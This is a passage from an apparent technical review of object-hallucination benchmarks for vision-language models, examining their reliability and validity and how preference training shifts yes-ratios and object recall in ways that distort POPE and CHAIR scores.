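The models differ widely in quality, which makes high coefficients like these two easy to reach. The size of the error is more useful, and is roughly the standard deviation of the scores multiplied by √(1 − *r*). POPE accuracy has a standard deviation of about 11 points across the checkpoints, so its error is about 0.2 points. A rerun could therefore close the tiny gaps between the base model and CLIP-DPO or SIMA in Lu and colleagues' comparison.

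For MMHal-Bench, the standard deviation is about 0.44 rating points and the error is about 0.15. Amirloo and colleagues' two ratings for one base model differ by about 0.1, which fits with this error.

### Rewording the questions

Yan and colleagues made parallel forms of the yes/no tests by negating each question and reversing its correct answer. For example, a question about whether there is a chair in the image becomes one about whether there is no chair. For the caption tests, they replaced "Describe the image." with "Provide a description of the image."

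They published each model's scores on both versions of five tests. The correlations in the table are calculated from those scores, and the one for POPE matches the 0.36 that Yan and colleagues report. The last two columns give the scores of LLaVA-1.5-7B, the base model in many of the experiments on AI feedback. These are accuracy on the first three tests, where higher is better, and hallucination rate on the two caption tests, where lower is better.

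| Benchmark | Correlation with the reworded version | LLaVA-1.5-7B, original | LLaVA-1.5-7B, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | 0.36 | 81.5 | 56.9 |
| AMBER questions | 0.36 | 74.4 | 52.7 |
| HallusionBench | 0.5 | 53.2 | 48.8 |
| AMBER captions | 0.53 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| OpenCHAIR | 0.55 | 49.6 | 48.9 |

(Yan and colleagues' detailed listing appears to have the POPE and AMBER headings swapped. The shares of "yes" answers and the scores elsewhere in the paper show which is which.)

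On the negated POPE, 12 of 19 checkpoints scored 50% or less, no better than chance. InstructBLIP with the Vicuna-13B language model had the highest accuracy on the original POPE, 83.3%, and answered "yes" to 46% of the questions. On the negated version it answered "no" to almost every question, with only 1.2% "yes" answers, and scored 49.9%.

A habit of answering "yes" can even raise a model's score on the reworded test. On AMBER, the correct answer is "yes" for a third of the original questions and two thirds of the negated ones. One version of MiniGPT-4 answered "yes" more than 70% of the time on both, and its accuracy rose from 46.1% on the original questions to 53.8% on the negated ones.

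It is debatable whether the negated questions are a fair parallel form. Parallel forms measure the same ability equally well, but a negated question also tests whether the model understands negation. The 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 fell only from 82.7% to 80.2% on POPE, while the 7-billion-parameter version fell by almost 25 points. Both use the same image encoder, so the smaller model's drop is more likely a language problem than a vision problem. The low coefficient is therefore good evidence that POPE scores depend on how a model handles the question, but weaker evidence that POPE measures vision badly with its usual questions.

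### Rewording the caption prompt

The two caption prompts mean the same thing, but some models wrote very different captions for the two. InstructBLIP with the Flan-T5-XXL language model averaged 105 words for the original AMBER prompt and 10 for the new one, and its CHAIR fell from 0.151 to 0.037. InstructBLIP with Vicuna-13B went from the worst CHAIR of the 18 checkpoints tested, 0.190, to the third best, 0.033. One version of BLIP-2 instead wrote longer captions for the new prompt, 18 words rather than 10, and its CHAIR rose from 0.037 to 0.096.

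Yan and colleagues conclude that differences in length make these scores unstable, because longer responses are more likely to contain a hallucination. Their data support this, but the instability is mostly in one model family, InstructBLIP. Without its four checkpoints, the correlation between scores from the two wordings rises from 0.53 to 0.87 for AMBER's captions and from 0.55 to 0.98 for OpenCHAIR.

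Both versions of LLaVA-1.5 wrote captions of over 70 words with either AMBER prompt, and their CHAIR scores barely changed between the two. This is reassuring for studies of AI feedback that use LLaVA-1.5, but the result may not hold for larger changes to the prompt, such as asking for a detailed description, or for a model that has learned from its preference data to write shorter captions.

### Agreement with human readers

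To test criterion validity, or agreement with human judgment, Yan and colleagues drew 100 items at random from each benchmark, and three evaluators with a background in language processing judged whether each of the models' responses contained a hallucination. MMHal-Bench, which has fewer than 100 items, was presumably used in full. Benchmarks with closed questions matched the evaluators' judgments better than those with free answers did. MMHal-Bench's correlation with the human judgments was 0.75.

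With 19 checkpoints, a measured correlation of 0.75 is compatible with a true value from about 0.45 to 0.90. The human verdicts also contain errors. Twenty checkpoints answering 100 items produce up to 2,000 responses per benchmark, and the reading took about three hours on average. Evaluators had about five seconds per response if each of them read everything, or 16 seconds if they divided the work, which is little time to check a 100-word description against a photograph.

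Yan and colleagues give examples of what the benchmarks miss:

- On POPE, a model said correctly that there was a backpack in the image, then added that it was on the ground next to a truck. A woman was wearing it, and there was no truck. POPE reads only the "yes" and marks the answer correct.
- On AMBER's questions, a model denied that a mountain was blue, which was right, but called it white. It was green.
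- In an AMBER caption, a model described several other players on a football field that had only two. "Player" is an object that is in the image, so CHAIR was 0.
- On MMHal-Bench, the question was which of two devices was larger, and the model compared an iPod with an iPhone. Neither device was an iPhone, but the judge rated the answer 5 out of 6, which means no hallucination.

In the first two examples, the benchmark correctly judged the answer to its question, but the evaluators marked hallucinations anywhere in the response. This broader standard explains part of the gap between a benchmark and its human readers. In the iPhone example, however, the judge missed an error of the kind it was meant to catch.

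High agreement with the evaluators wouldn't show that a benchmark measures grounding in general. The evaluators read responses that the benchmark had already collected, so the comparison tests the scoring, not the choice of questions. A test that asked only about chairs, with correct labels, could agree with people almost perfectly and still be a poor measure of how well a model reads signs or judges distances. *Validity concerns with the Revised Study Process Questionnaire (R-SPQ-2F)*, a study of a questionnaire for students, points out that a test can be reliable without being valid. It treats criterion validity as one of three kinds of validity to check, alongside content validity and construct validity (whether the scores reflect the underlying trait). Yan and colleagues' indicators don't include construct validity.

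The 0.75 also applies only to the judge that Yan and colleagues tested. *DreamRealm* (2026), which reports MMHal-Bench alongside AMBER and HallusionBench, uses Qwen3.8-flash as the judge and doesn't show it the image. This judge could agree with people more or less closely than theirs did.

Some newer benchmarks include checks of their judges. For *PVFH-Bench* (2026), people graded 200 responses without seeing Qwen3.5-Flash's labels, and agreed with the labels on 95.5% of them. The same audit found that 95.3% of the labels for objects in the image were valid, as were 99.1% of those for absent objects. The 95.5% is a rate of agreement on single responses, while Yan and colleagues' 0.75 is a correlation across models, so the two can't be compared directly. A judge that is right 95.5% of the time can still put two models in the wrong order if they differ by only a point or two and the judge's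 mistakes favour one of them.

### How an inconsistent benchmark limits agreement with others

Psychologists have a formula for how far unreliability weakens a correlation. Classical test theory treats each observed score as a true score plus an error, *X = T + E*. Reliability is the share of the variance in the observed scores that comes from the true scores:

$$\rho_X = \frac{\text{var}(T_X)}{\text{var}(T_X) + \text{var}(E_X)}$$

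If two forms of a test are truly parallel, the correlation between them equals this reliability. Now take two different benchmarks, *X* and *Y*, whose errors are unrelated to each other and to the true scores. The errors then add nothing to the covariance of the observed scores, but they still add to each benchmark's variance. Dividing the covariance by the larger standard deviations gives the attenuation formula, which *A standard for test reliability in group research* traces to Spearman:

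$$\rho_{XY} = \rho_{T_X T_Y}\sqrt{\rho_X \rho_Y}$$

The observed correlation between two benchmarks can't exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities, because the correlation between their true scores can't exceed 1. If we use the parallel-forms coefficients as reliabilities (0.36 for POPE and 0.53 for AMBER's captions), the two could correlate at most √(0.36 × 0.53), or about 0.44, even if they measured exactly the same ability.

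Yan and colleagues' scores let us compare this ceiling with the actual correlations between the benchmarks in their original wording. In the table, a positive sign means that two benchmarks favour the same models.

| Pair of benchmarks | Checkpoints | Ceiling | Actual correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPE and AMBER captions | 17 | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| AMBER captions and OpenCHAIR | 18 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
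| POPE and AMBER questions | 19 | 0.36 | 0.92 |

Two of the three pairs are well above the ceiling, which should be impossible. Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain a gap as large as that between 0.36 and 0.92. The errors are more likely related, which breaks the formula's assumption that they are independent. *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error* shows that an error common to both measures adds a positive or negative term to their covariance.

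Benchmarks with the same format agree partly because the same model habits affect scores on both, producing common errors. Both caption tests give the model nearly the same prompt, so InstructBLIP's long captions raise its hallucination rate on both. POPE and AMBER both use questions in the positive form, so a model that can't handle negation loses no points on either. Such habits may also have contributed to the 0.86 between the two caption tests in Lu and colleagues' comparison.

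POPE asks yes/no questions while AMBER's caption test scores captions, and the correlation between them is 0.23, below the ceiling of 0.44. Dividing 0.23 by 0.44 gives an estimate of about 0.5 for the correlation without measurement error, a correction that *The reliability paradox* also applies to psychological tasks. These figures suggest that noise explains some of the disagreement between the two formats, but a good part would remain even if both tests were perfectly consistent. The estimate is rough because it is based on only 17 checkpoints.

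The ceiling also depends on which kind of reliability is used to calculate it. If everyone uses POPE's original questions, the wording has the same effect in every run and adds no random error. The rerun coefficient of 0.9996 then applies, and with MMHal-Bench's 0.88 it gives a ceiling of 0.94, so unreliability would hardly limit agreement. The lower ceiling applies when the aim is to measure an ability that shouldn't depend on how a question is phrased, and claims about hallucination are usually about such an ability.

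### Models trained from the same base model

Yan and colleagues chose their checkpoints without regard to AI feedback, and the checkpoints' POPE accuracy ranges from 54.8% to 83.3%. Versions of one base model trained on different preference data differ much less. If the measurement error stays the same, reliability is lower for these more similar models because error makes up more of the variance. *Measurement properties, interpretability and feasibility of instruments measuring oral health*, a review of medical questionnaires, gives the similarity of the patients studied as one reason some questionnaires had poor reliability.

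The same could easily happen on MMHal-Bench. The ratings of the seven LLaVA-1.6 models in Amirloo and colleagues' main comparison, including the untrained one, have a standard deviation of about 0.14, while the error estimated from Yan and colleagues' rerun is about 0.15. If the error is the same size in both studies, which is uncertain because the judges may differ, most of the variation among those seven models could be noise. Their order might then change on a second run, and the benchmark's coefficient of 0.88 would not apply to them.

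Rerun error is less of a problem for POPE, where it is about 0.2 points, compared with the 4.6 points that the model trained on all of VLFeedback lost. The effect of rewording is harder to judge, because training on preferences can change how readily a model answers "yes" or how long its captions are, and Yan and colleagues' results show that both interact with the wording of a prompt. Testing this would require running several trained versions of one base model on the original and reworded benchmarks.

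## Why can a model improve in captions and get worse on yes/no questions?

In Lu and colleagues' comparison, RLAIF-V had the best score of the nine trained models on AMBER's captions and the worst on POPE. The most likely explanation is that training on captions makes a model claim less. Such a model also answers "yes" less often, which can lower its POPE score even when it makes fewer false claims.

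### How training on captions changes yes/no answers

Much of the preference data consists of image descriptions. RLAIF-V's scoring counts only wrong claims, so a description isn't penalized for leaving out an object that is hard to make out, but may be penalized for mentioning it. The pairs that Lu and colleagues made for APASI also discourage mentioning such objects. Each sentence they insert into a rejected response begins with a template such as "There is a …" or "In the background, a … can be seen", followed by an object that the original description doesn't mention. DPO then lowers the probability of these sentences relative to the original ones.

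APASI's pairs contain no yes/no questions. But answering "yes" to "Is there a chair in the image?" makes the same claim as writing "There is a chair", and the same weights produce both, so training that makes a model less likely to write the sentence could easily make it less likely to answer "yes" too. Lee (2026), in *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?*, found a sign of the first effect in captions. RLAIF-V gave invented objects a much lower probability than its base model did, but it also lowered the probability of objects that were in the image.

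To see how this affects a score, suppose a made-up test has 50 questions about objects that are in the images and 50 about objects that are not.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" to the 50 present objects | 45 | 36 |
| "Yes" to the 50 absent objects | 8 | 3 |
| Yes ratio | 53% | 39% |
| Accuracy | 87% | 83% |
| F1 | 0.87 | 0.81 |

False claims fall by more than half, from 8 to 3. Accuracy still falls, because the model loses nine correct "yes" answers while removing only five wrong ones. F1 falls further. It is twice the number of correct "yes" answers, divided by that doubled number plus all the errors, so it goes from 90/(90 + 8 + 5) to 72/(72 + 3 + 14). The formula doesn't include correct "no" answers, so the five the model gained don't directly raise its score.

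The same change can look like an improvement on a test with more "no" questions. On AMBER, two thirds of the questions have the answer "no", and F1 treats "no" as the positive answer. With 50 present and 100 absent objects and the same rates of saying "yes", accuracy rises slightly, from 86.0% to 86.7%, and AMBER's F1 rises from 0.89 to 0.90. This fits Lu and colleagues' results, in which all nine trained models beat the base model on AMBER's questions but only two did on POPE. The mix of questions can't be the whole explanation, since the gains they measured on AMBER were between 6 and 12 points.

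### A base model that says "yes" less often

Lee tested the explanation on POPE with LLaVA-1.5-7B and four public models trained from it: RLAIF-V, CSR, HA-DPO and CHAIR-DPO, which builds its preferences from CHAIR scores. If training only made a model less likely to answer "yes", making the base model equally unlikely to do so should produce the same POPE score.

For each question, a model assigns one probability to "yes" and another to "no". Lee added a constant *c* to the base model's log-odds, so that it answers "yes" when

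$$\log\frac{p(\text{yes})}{p(\text{no})} + c > 0$$

A negative *c* turns the least certain "yes" answers into "no". It adds no information about the image and doesn't change how the model ranks questions by how likely the answer is to be "yes". Lee chose *c* on half of the images so that the base model's yes ratio matched the trained model's, then compared the two models' accuracy on the other half.

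The table gives the results for POPE's adversarial set, in percent. Lee reports accuracy and the yes ratio. The columns on present and absent objects follow from these because half of the questions have the answer "yes". The share of present objects that get a "yes" is accuracy plus yes ratio minus 50, and the share of absent objects that get a "yes" is yes ratio minus accuracy plus 50.

| Model | Yes ratio | Accuracy | "Yes" to present objects | "Yes" to absent objects | Accuracy minus that of the shifted base model |
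|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 43.9 | 85.1 | 79.0 | 8.8 | – |
| RLAIF-V | 34.6 | 81.7 | 66.3 | 2.9 | −0.17 |
| HA-DPO | 41.2 | 83.7 | 74.9 | 7.5 | −0.79 |
| CHAIR-DPO | 42.3 | 84.8 | 77.1 | 7.5 | +0.08 |
| CSR | 43.7 | 85.1 | 78.8 | 8.6 | +0.02 |

RLAIF-V follows the pattern of the invented example. It removes about two thirds of the base model's false "yes" answers, but it loses more than twice as many correct "yes" answers. Its accuracy is 3.4 points below the base model's on this set, 4.9 points below on the popular set and 5.6 points below on the random set. The loss is largest on the random set because the base model answers "yes" for only 2.2% of the absent objects there, which leaves few errors to remove.

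Shifting the base model reproduces these losses almost exactly. Across the four trained models and three question sets, the trained model and the shifted base model differ in accuracy by at most 0.8 points and give the same answer to 94.1% to 99.4% of questions. For RLAIF-V, the differences are at most 0.2 points, and all three confidence intervals include zero. Three of the other nine intervals exclude zero, two in the trained model's favour and one against it. Lee did not correct for multiple comparisons.

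RLAIF-V's low POPE score is therefore not evidence that training damaged its vision. The test also shows no sign of improvement, since RLAIF-V should have beaten a base model with the same yes ratio if it had become better at telling present objects from absent ones. Most of the evidence comes from RLAIF-V, because CSR's yes ratio hardly changed and its agreement with the shifted base model is therefore weak evidence.

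A rise in the yes ratio can have the opposite effect. Lee tested POVID separately, because its captions mention as many of the objects in the image as the base model's do. Its yes ratio was 2.6 to 4.4 points above the base model's. The base model answers "yes" too rarely for a test where half the correct answers are "yes", so the higher ratio probably helps explain why POVID beat the base model on POPE in Lu and colleagues' comparison. Compared with a base model with the same yes ratio, POVID was 0.16 points better on the random set, but 0.85 points worse on the popular set and 0.37 points worse on the adversarial set.

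Lee's results also help resolve the dispute over RLAIF-V's POPE score, which is much lower in Lu and colleagues' paper than in Zou and colleagues'. Lee reports an accuracy between 81.7% and 82.8% for RLAIF-V, and the shares of "yes" answers calculated from it give an average F1 of 78.9, the same as Lu and colleagues'. The lower score is therefore probably right for the public version of RLAIF-V, so the versions of the correlation between AMBER's captions and POPE that assume a higher score are less likely to be correct.

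### Describing the image before answering

Lu and colleagues offer a related explanation for why APASI scores below the base model on POPE. They designed their training data to improve descriptions, and it did not directly train the model to answer closed questions. To let the answers benefit from the better descriptions, they repeated POPE with the prompt "Describe the image and answer the question." The table shows F1 with both prompts.

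| Model | Standard prompt | Describe first | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 85.9 | 86.9 | 1.0 |
| APASI-Base | 85.6 | 87.0 | 1.4 |
| APASI-IACL | 85.0 | 87.0 | 2.0 |
| APASI-Scaled | 85.0 | 87.4 | 2.4 |

With the new prompt, all three trained models score slightly above the base model instead of slightly below it. Models that hallucinate less in their captions gain more, as Lu and colleagues' explanation predicts. This suggests that the trained models have learned something useful that they don't apply when they must answer immediately.

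The evidence for this is modest. Two of the three trained models end only 0.1 points above the base model, a gap that a second run could reverse. Lu and colleagues don't report yes ratios, so we can't tell whether the description made the trained models better at recognising objects or only more willing to say "yes". They also didn't try the prompt on RLAIF-V, which would have been a much harder test because its deficit is seven points.

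If the format of the training data matters, adding yes/no questions to it should help on POPE. Amirloo and colleagues did this on a small scale in their method BDHS. Their data includes some short answers that start with "yes" or "no". For these, they swapped "yes" and "no" in half of the rejected responses, which directly trained the model to prefer the right answer. BDHS beat every public preference set on POPE, but it also had higher object recall, so the yes/no questions may not be the cause.

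POPE scores and object recall moved together in most of Amirloo and colleagues' experiments. Of the six models they trained on VLFeedback, POVID and RLHF-V, the four with lower recall than the base model also scored lower on POPE, and the two with higher recall scored higher. The base model was LLaVA-1.6, so the link between naming fewer objects and saying "yes" less often may not be limited to LLaVA-1.5. Without yes ratios for these models, this evidence is indirect.

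### Wrong labels among the "yes" questions

POPE's correct answers come from the COCO object labels, some of which are wrong. In *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) checked the labels behind all of POPE's questions on its 500 COCO images. Two people had to agree on whether each object was visible, not visible or ambiguous.

| Answer according to POPE | Correct | Wrong | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
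| "Yes" | 76.9% | 9.3% | 13.8% |
| "No" | 94.0% | 1.7% | 4.3% |

When a "yes" label was wrong, COCO's annotators had usually mistaken one object for a similar one, such as a scooter for a motorcycle, parsley on a plate for broccoli, or a kite carried over someone's shoulder for an umbrella. When a "no" label was wrong, they had mostly missed something hard to see, such as a person behind glass or a strip of carrot in coleslaw. The ambiguous cases depend on definitions, such as whether a teddy bear counts as a bear.

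This imbalance puts a cautious model at a disadvantage. If the picture shows a scooter and POPE wrongly expects a "yes" when it asks about a motorcycle, a model loses a point for correctly answering "no", and a model that says "yes" too easily gains one. Questions wrongly labeled "yes" are more than five times as common as questions wrongly labeled "no".

Two models with perfect vision could still get different scores. Suppose both answer every clear case correctly, but a strict one says "no" in all ambiguous cases and a lenient one says "yes". Based on Neuhaus and Hein's figures, the strict model would have an accuracy of about 88% and an F1 of 0.86 on the original labels, and the lenient one about 92% and 0.92. The strict model would score no better than many real models.

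Most of Amirloo and colleagues' models stayed at about this level, scoring between 86% and 88% on POPE even when they improved on other benchmarks. The researchers checked 100 answers that POPE counted as errors and found that the official answer was wrong or debatable in up to 20% of them. For one image, the official answer was that there was no car, although whether the vehicle shown is a car or a truck depends on the country. Amirloo and colleagues think good models could exceed 90% without such questions, but correcting a fifth of the errors of a model with 87% accuracy would raise its accuracy only to 89.6%. The 20% estimate may be low, though. When Neuhaus and Hein scored a Vicuna version of LLaVA-NeXT, which is from the same model family, its errors fell by about a third with the corrected labels.

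For the corrected test, RePOPE, Neuhaus and Hein reversed the wrong labels and dropped the ambiguous questions. They then compared the F1 scores of 17 models on the old and new labels. Grouping the models by how often they said "yes" on the original test gives a clear pattern:

| Yes ratio on POPE | Models | Change in rank on RePOPE |
|---|---|---|
| Below 45% | 6 | All rose, by 3 to 10 places |
| 45% to 50% | 6 | Two rose and four fell, by 1 to 5 places |
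| Above 50% | 5 | All fell, by 6 to 10 places |

InternVL2.5-26B ranked first on POPE but tenth on RePOPE, while PaliGemma2-3B rose from fourteenth to fourth. PaliGemma2-3B failed to confirm 305 objects on POPE but only 117 on RePOPE, so most of its apparent misses were on questions with wrong or ambiguous labels. Spearman's rho between the two rankings, calculated here from the published positions, is almost zero, partly because only 4.4 points separate first and last place on POPE.

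Saying "yes" less often improves a model's RePOPE score only up to a point. The correct answer is "yes" for about 43% of the questions, and the three best models say "yes" to between 42.6% and 44.3% of them. PaliGemma-3B, which says "yes" least often, only rises from last place to fourteenth.

Neuhaus and Hein did not test LLaVA-1.5 or any model trained from it, so we don't know how much RePOPE would change RLAIF-V's position. But wrong labels can't explain all of the objects it missed. In Lee's test, RLAIF-V said "yes" to 66.3% of POPE's "yes" questions, while 76.9% of these questions are about objects that are clearly there. Even if all of its "yes" answers were about clearly present objects, it missed at least one in eight of those objects.

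Two of the models that fell, the MPO versions of InternVL2.5, had additional preference training. They answer "yes" more often than the versions without it, 53.8% against 52.8% for the 8-billion-parameter model and 58.3% against 54.0% for the 26-billion-parameter one. Like POVID, they show that preference training doesn't always make a model more cautious. Whether it makes a model more or less cautious probably depends on the training data.

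### Do gains on closed questions carry over to free text?

The conflict between the two formats also appears in models that differ in more than their preference training. In *THRONE*, Kaul, Li and colleagues (2024) tested a range of vision-language models on both formats and found that models that gave fewer false answers to closed questions often hallucinated more in free text.

Comparing the two formats fairly requires the same list of objects for both. Kaul and colleagues asked each model to describe an image in detail. Open language models then read the description and answered whether it implied that each type of object in the dataset was in the image. Because a single language model can misread a description, they used several models and several wordings of each question, and kept an answer only when all of them agreed. This gave a yes/no table for each description, which they compared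 with the true labels. Their main score is F0.5, averaged over object types.

Kaul and colleagues also ran a complete version of POPE. They argue that the original greatly underestimates how many false "yes" answers a model would give, because it asks about only three absent objects per image. POPE's equal numbers of "yes" and "no" questions are also part of the reason that a model can score worse after becoming more cautious. Suppose that an image contains 5 of COCO's 80 types and that a model says "yes" at the same rates as in the invented example. Its F1 over all 80 questions would rise from 0.42 before training to 0.55 after it, whereas F1 fell from 0.87 to 0.81 on the balanced test. The effect would be smaller for real models, which make fewer false claims about randomly chosen objects than the example assumes.

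Two examples from Kaul and colleagues show that each format can produce errors that don't appear in the other. In one, a model correctly said that a picture of a fruit shop contained no apples or oranges when asked about each, but when it described the same picture, it placed apples on the left and oranges in the middle. In the other, LLaVA-1.5 described a man hanging clothes on a line behind a car without mentioning a traffic light. When asked whether there was one, it wrongly said yes and added that the man was standing near it.

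Part of the reason is that a yes/no question names the object and the model only has to accept or reject it, whereas in a description the model chooses which objects to mention, and its earlier sentences influence the choice. Lu and colleagues found that 98% of the objects that LLaVA-1.5 invented were ones that tend to appear alongside the correct objects in the description. Removing only the first sentence from its descriptions lowered the share with an invented object from 51.0% to 49.8%, while removing only the fifth lowered it to 37.0%. Training that stops a model from inventing objects late in a long description fixes a problem that doesn't arise in a one-word answer, so it may have little effect on POPE.

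Kaul and colleagues' finding is limited evidence about AI feedback because their models come from different developers and differ in their language models, image encoders and training data. Any of these differences could make one model better at descriptions and another at closed questions. Improving on one format also doesn't have to make a model worse on the other. When Kaul and colleagues added examples to the data used for ordinary instruction training, the resulting models hallucinated much less in free text without getting worse on closed questions. Zou and colleagues likewise report small gains for Qwen2.5-VL on both formats.

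## How much of the gain in captions comes from naming fewer objects?

A model that is less likely to report an object can lose points on POPE because it answers "yes" less often. In captions, the same tendency lowers CHAIRi (lower is better), which doesn't penalize omissions.

Suppose a model could name six objects in a picture, with a 98%, 95%, 90%, 80%, 60% and 40% chance that each is really there. If it names all six, about 1.4 will be wrong on average, for a CHAIRi of 23%. If it names only the four most likely, about 0.4 will be wrong, for a CHAIRi of 9%. The rate falls by more than half, although the model recognizes objects no better and the caption loses one correct object on average. Leaving out any object that is more likely to be wrong than the average named object lowers the rate.

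### Fewer objects in captions of similar length

Lee measured how much of this happens after preference training, using LLaVA-1.5-7B and the four trained models from the POPE test. Each model described 500 random COCO images in response to the prompt "Please describe this image in detail." All columns in the table except the last two are percentages.

| Model | CHAIRi | Distinct-object rate | Object recall | Object F1 | Object types per caption | Words per caption |
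|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 14.4 | 26.4 | 80.5 | 76.9 | 3.2 | 90 |
| RLAIF-V | 3.4 | 7.4 | 68.4 | 78.7 | 2.2 | 93 |
| CHAIR-DPO | 3.9 | 7.3 | 65.1 | 76.5 | 2.1 | 78 |
| CSR | 5.5 | 11.4 | 66.0 | 75.7 | 2.2 | 75 |
| HA-DPO | 12.1 | 21.5 | 76.2 | 77.3 | 2.8 | 84 |

The distinct-object rate counts each type of object once per caption, whereas CHAIRi counts every mention. If a caption mentions a real dog five times and an invented umbrella once, its CHAIRi is 17% and its distinct-object rate is 50%. The choice matters because 57% to 65% of the mentions in these captions repeat a type the caption already named. The F1 in the table combines recall with the distinct-object rate.

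All four trained models have lower hallucination rates and lower recall than the base model. One photograph of a truck shows how the two are connected. The base model's caption named a truck, a car, a fire hydrant and a traffic light, but only the truck was in the photograph. RLAIF-V's 82-word caption named none of COCO's 80 object types, so its CHAIR score included no errors even though it missed the truck. On AMBER, Cover fell from 51.8% for the base model to between 45.1% and 50.0% for the trained models.

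The order of the models depends on whether the metric includes recall. HA-DPO is last of the four on CHAIRi but second on F1. Lee resampled the images 1,000 times to calculate 95% intervals for such differences. HA-DPO's last place on CHAIRi is statistically significant, because the next-worst model, CSR, is 6.6 points better, with an interval from 4.1 to 10.0.

Its second place on F1 is much less certain. No trained model's F1 differs significantly from the base model's on these images, and Lee did not test the trained models' F1 scores against one another. On a second set of 500 COCO images, HA-DPO had the largest F1 gain of the four, at 1.2 points, but this wasn't significant either. The only significant change on that set was CSR's loss of 2.0 points.

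The order also depends on how F1 is defined. If precision is 1 − CHAIRi, so that repeated mentions count, HA-DPO has the highest F1 of the four models at 81.6, followed by RLAIF-V at 80.1 and the other two at just under 78. All four then score below the base model's 83.0.

### Comparing the models at equal recall

To find out how much of the lower hallucination rate comes from lower recall, Lee made the base model name fewer objects too, without further training. A model writes one token at a time and finishes when it chooses an end-of-sequence token. The method adds a constant *b*, called a bias, to this token's score at every step, and a larger *b* makes the model stop earlier. Plotting the hallucination rate against recall for each value of *b* gives a curve that shows the hallucination rate the base model reaches at each level of recall by stopping sooner.

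This takes only one run, because Lee used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable token. The program records how probable the end token was at each step and how probable the best alternative was. With a bias, the model would write exactly the same words until the first step at which

$$\ell_t(\text{end}) + b \geq \max_{v \neq \text{end}} \ell_t(v)$$

where *ℓₜ(v)* is the log-probability of token *v* at step *t*. The program cuts the caption there. For example, suppose the end token trails the best alternative by 4.0 after a caption's second sentence and by 2.3 after its third, and by more everywhere before that. A bias of 3 then cuts the caption after the third sentence, and a bias of 5 after the second.

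Let *H* be the hallucination rate, *R* the recall, and *S(r)* the base model's hallucination rate on the curve at recall *r*. Lee defines three quantities:

$$\Delta_{\text{raw}} = H_{\text{base}} - H_{\text{trained}} \qquad \Delta_S = S(R_{\text{trained}}) - H_{\text{trained}} \qquad s = 1 - \frac{\Delta_S}{\Delta_{\text{raw}}}$$

The raw gain *Δ_raw* is the improvement that papers usually report. The stopping-controlled gain *Δ_S* is the gain that remains when the base model has the same recall as the trained one. The stopping share *s* is the fraction of the raw gain that early stopping reproduces.

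RLAIF-V lowers CHAIRi from the base model's 14.39 to 3.39, a raw gain of 11.00 points. When the base model stops early enough to match RLAIF-V's recall of about 68%, its CHAIRi is 7.65. The controlled gain is therefore 7.65 − 3.39 = 4.26 points, and the stopping share is 1 − 4.26/11.00, or 61%.

Lee split the images in half as in the POPE test, then swapped the halves and repeated this for five random splits, to avoid fitting the bias to the noise in one set of images.

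Each cell in the table gives the raw gain, the gain that remains at equal recall, and the stopping share in brackets. An asterisk means that the interval for the remaining gain excludes zero.

| Model | First COCO set | Second COCO set | AMBER captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | 11.0 → 4.3* (61%) | 11.9 → 5.0* (58%) | 4.5 → 3.6* (20%) |
| CHAIR-DPO | 10.5 → 2.4* (77%) | 11.8 → 4.6* (61%) | 4.4 → 1.6* (64%) |
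| CSR | 8.9 → 1.3 (86%) | 9.6 → 2.5* (74%) | 3.1 → −0.1 (103%) |
| HA-DPO | 2.3 → −1.5 (164%) | 4.2 → 1.1 (74%) | 0.9 → −0.1 (115%) |

On the two COCO sets, early stopping reproduces 58% to 86% of the gains of RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR. RLAIF-V and CHAIR-DPO keep a significant gain over early stopping on all three tests, so naming fewer objects can't explain all of their improvement. On AMBER, early stopping reproduces only 20% of RLAIF-V's gain because RLAIF-V's Cover is 1.8 points below the base model's.

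CSR is a borderline case. Its interval on the first COCO set includes zero (−0.03 to 2.75) when the base model processes 32 images at a time, but not when it processes 16 (0.16 to 2.82). HA-DPO shows no significant gain at equal recall on any test. Its raw gain is so small that dividing by it gives a nearly meaningless share, with an interval of −432% to 897% on the first set.

Comparing models at equal recall can also reveal a difference that a hallucination rate alone doesn't show. RLAIF-V's and CHAIR-DPO's raw gains don't differ significantly on the first COCO set or on AMBER, but at equal recall RLAIF-V is ahead by 1.9 points on COCO and 2.0 on AMBER, and both differences are significant.

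The curve shows what a model can gain by naming fewer objects when its vision hasn't changed. Lee makes no claim about what caused the trained models' gains, and the stopping share doesn't mean that training taught these models to stop early. RLAIF-V, for example, writes slightly longer captions than its base model.

### Why matching caption length misses the effect

Besides recall, caption length is a possible basis for a fair comparison. In *Toward a Stable, Fair, and Comprehensive Evaluation of Object Hallucination*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2024) proposed LeHaCE, a method that compares models at equal caption length. They gave 12 models 25 instructions to describe the same 256 COCO images. For every model, instructions that produced longer captions also produced higher CHAIRi, with correlations from 0.75 to 0.99.

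LeHaCE fits a straight line through the 25 points for each model:

$$\text{LeHaCE}(\ell) = \beta\,\ell + \alpha$$

Here *ℓ* is the average caption length in words, and the result is the expected CHAIRi at that length. The slope *β* is a second metric for how quickly hallucinations increase as captions get longer. The line is 0.138*ℓ* − 0.407 for InstructBLIP and 0.054*ℓ* + 6.135 for the original LLaVA. At 20 words, the expected CHAIRi is 2.4 for InstructBLIP and 7.2 for LLaVA. The lines cross at about 78 words, so InstructBLIP does better on captions shorter than that and LLaVA does better on longer ones.

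LeHaCE also makes scores more stable when the instructions change. Wei and colleagues drew three separate sets of instructions and compared each model's scores across them. With five or more instructions in each set, LeHaCE's CHAIRi varied less than a plain average of the scores for all 12 models on COCO. With eight, LeHaCE reduced InstructBLIP's standard deviation from 36% of its mean score to 10%. InstructBLIP was also the family whose scores changed most when Yan and colleagues reworded the caption prompt, so controlling for length addresses a real weakness in these tests.

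Matching captions by length doesn't detect the effect that Lee found, though. Early stopping reproduced only 0% to 24% of the gains when the bias was set to match the trained model's word count instead of its recall. RLAIF-V writes 93 words per caption and the base model 90, so matching by length leaves the base model's captions unchanged, and the full 11 points still count as RLAIF-V's gain. But the base model names 3.2 types of object per caption and RLAIF-V names 2.2. The base model has to stop after about 52 words to match RLAIF-V's recall.

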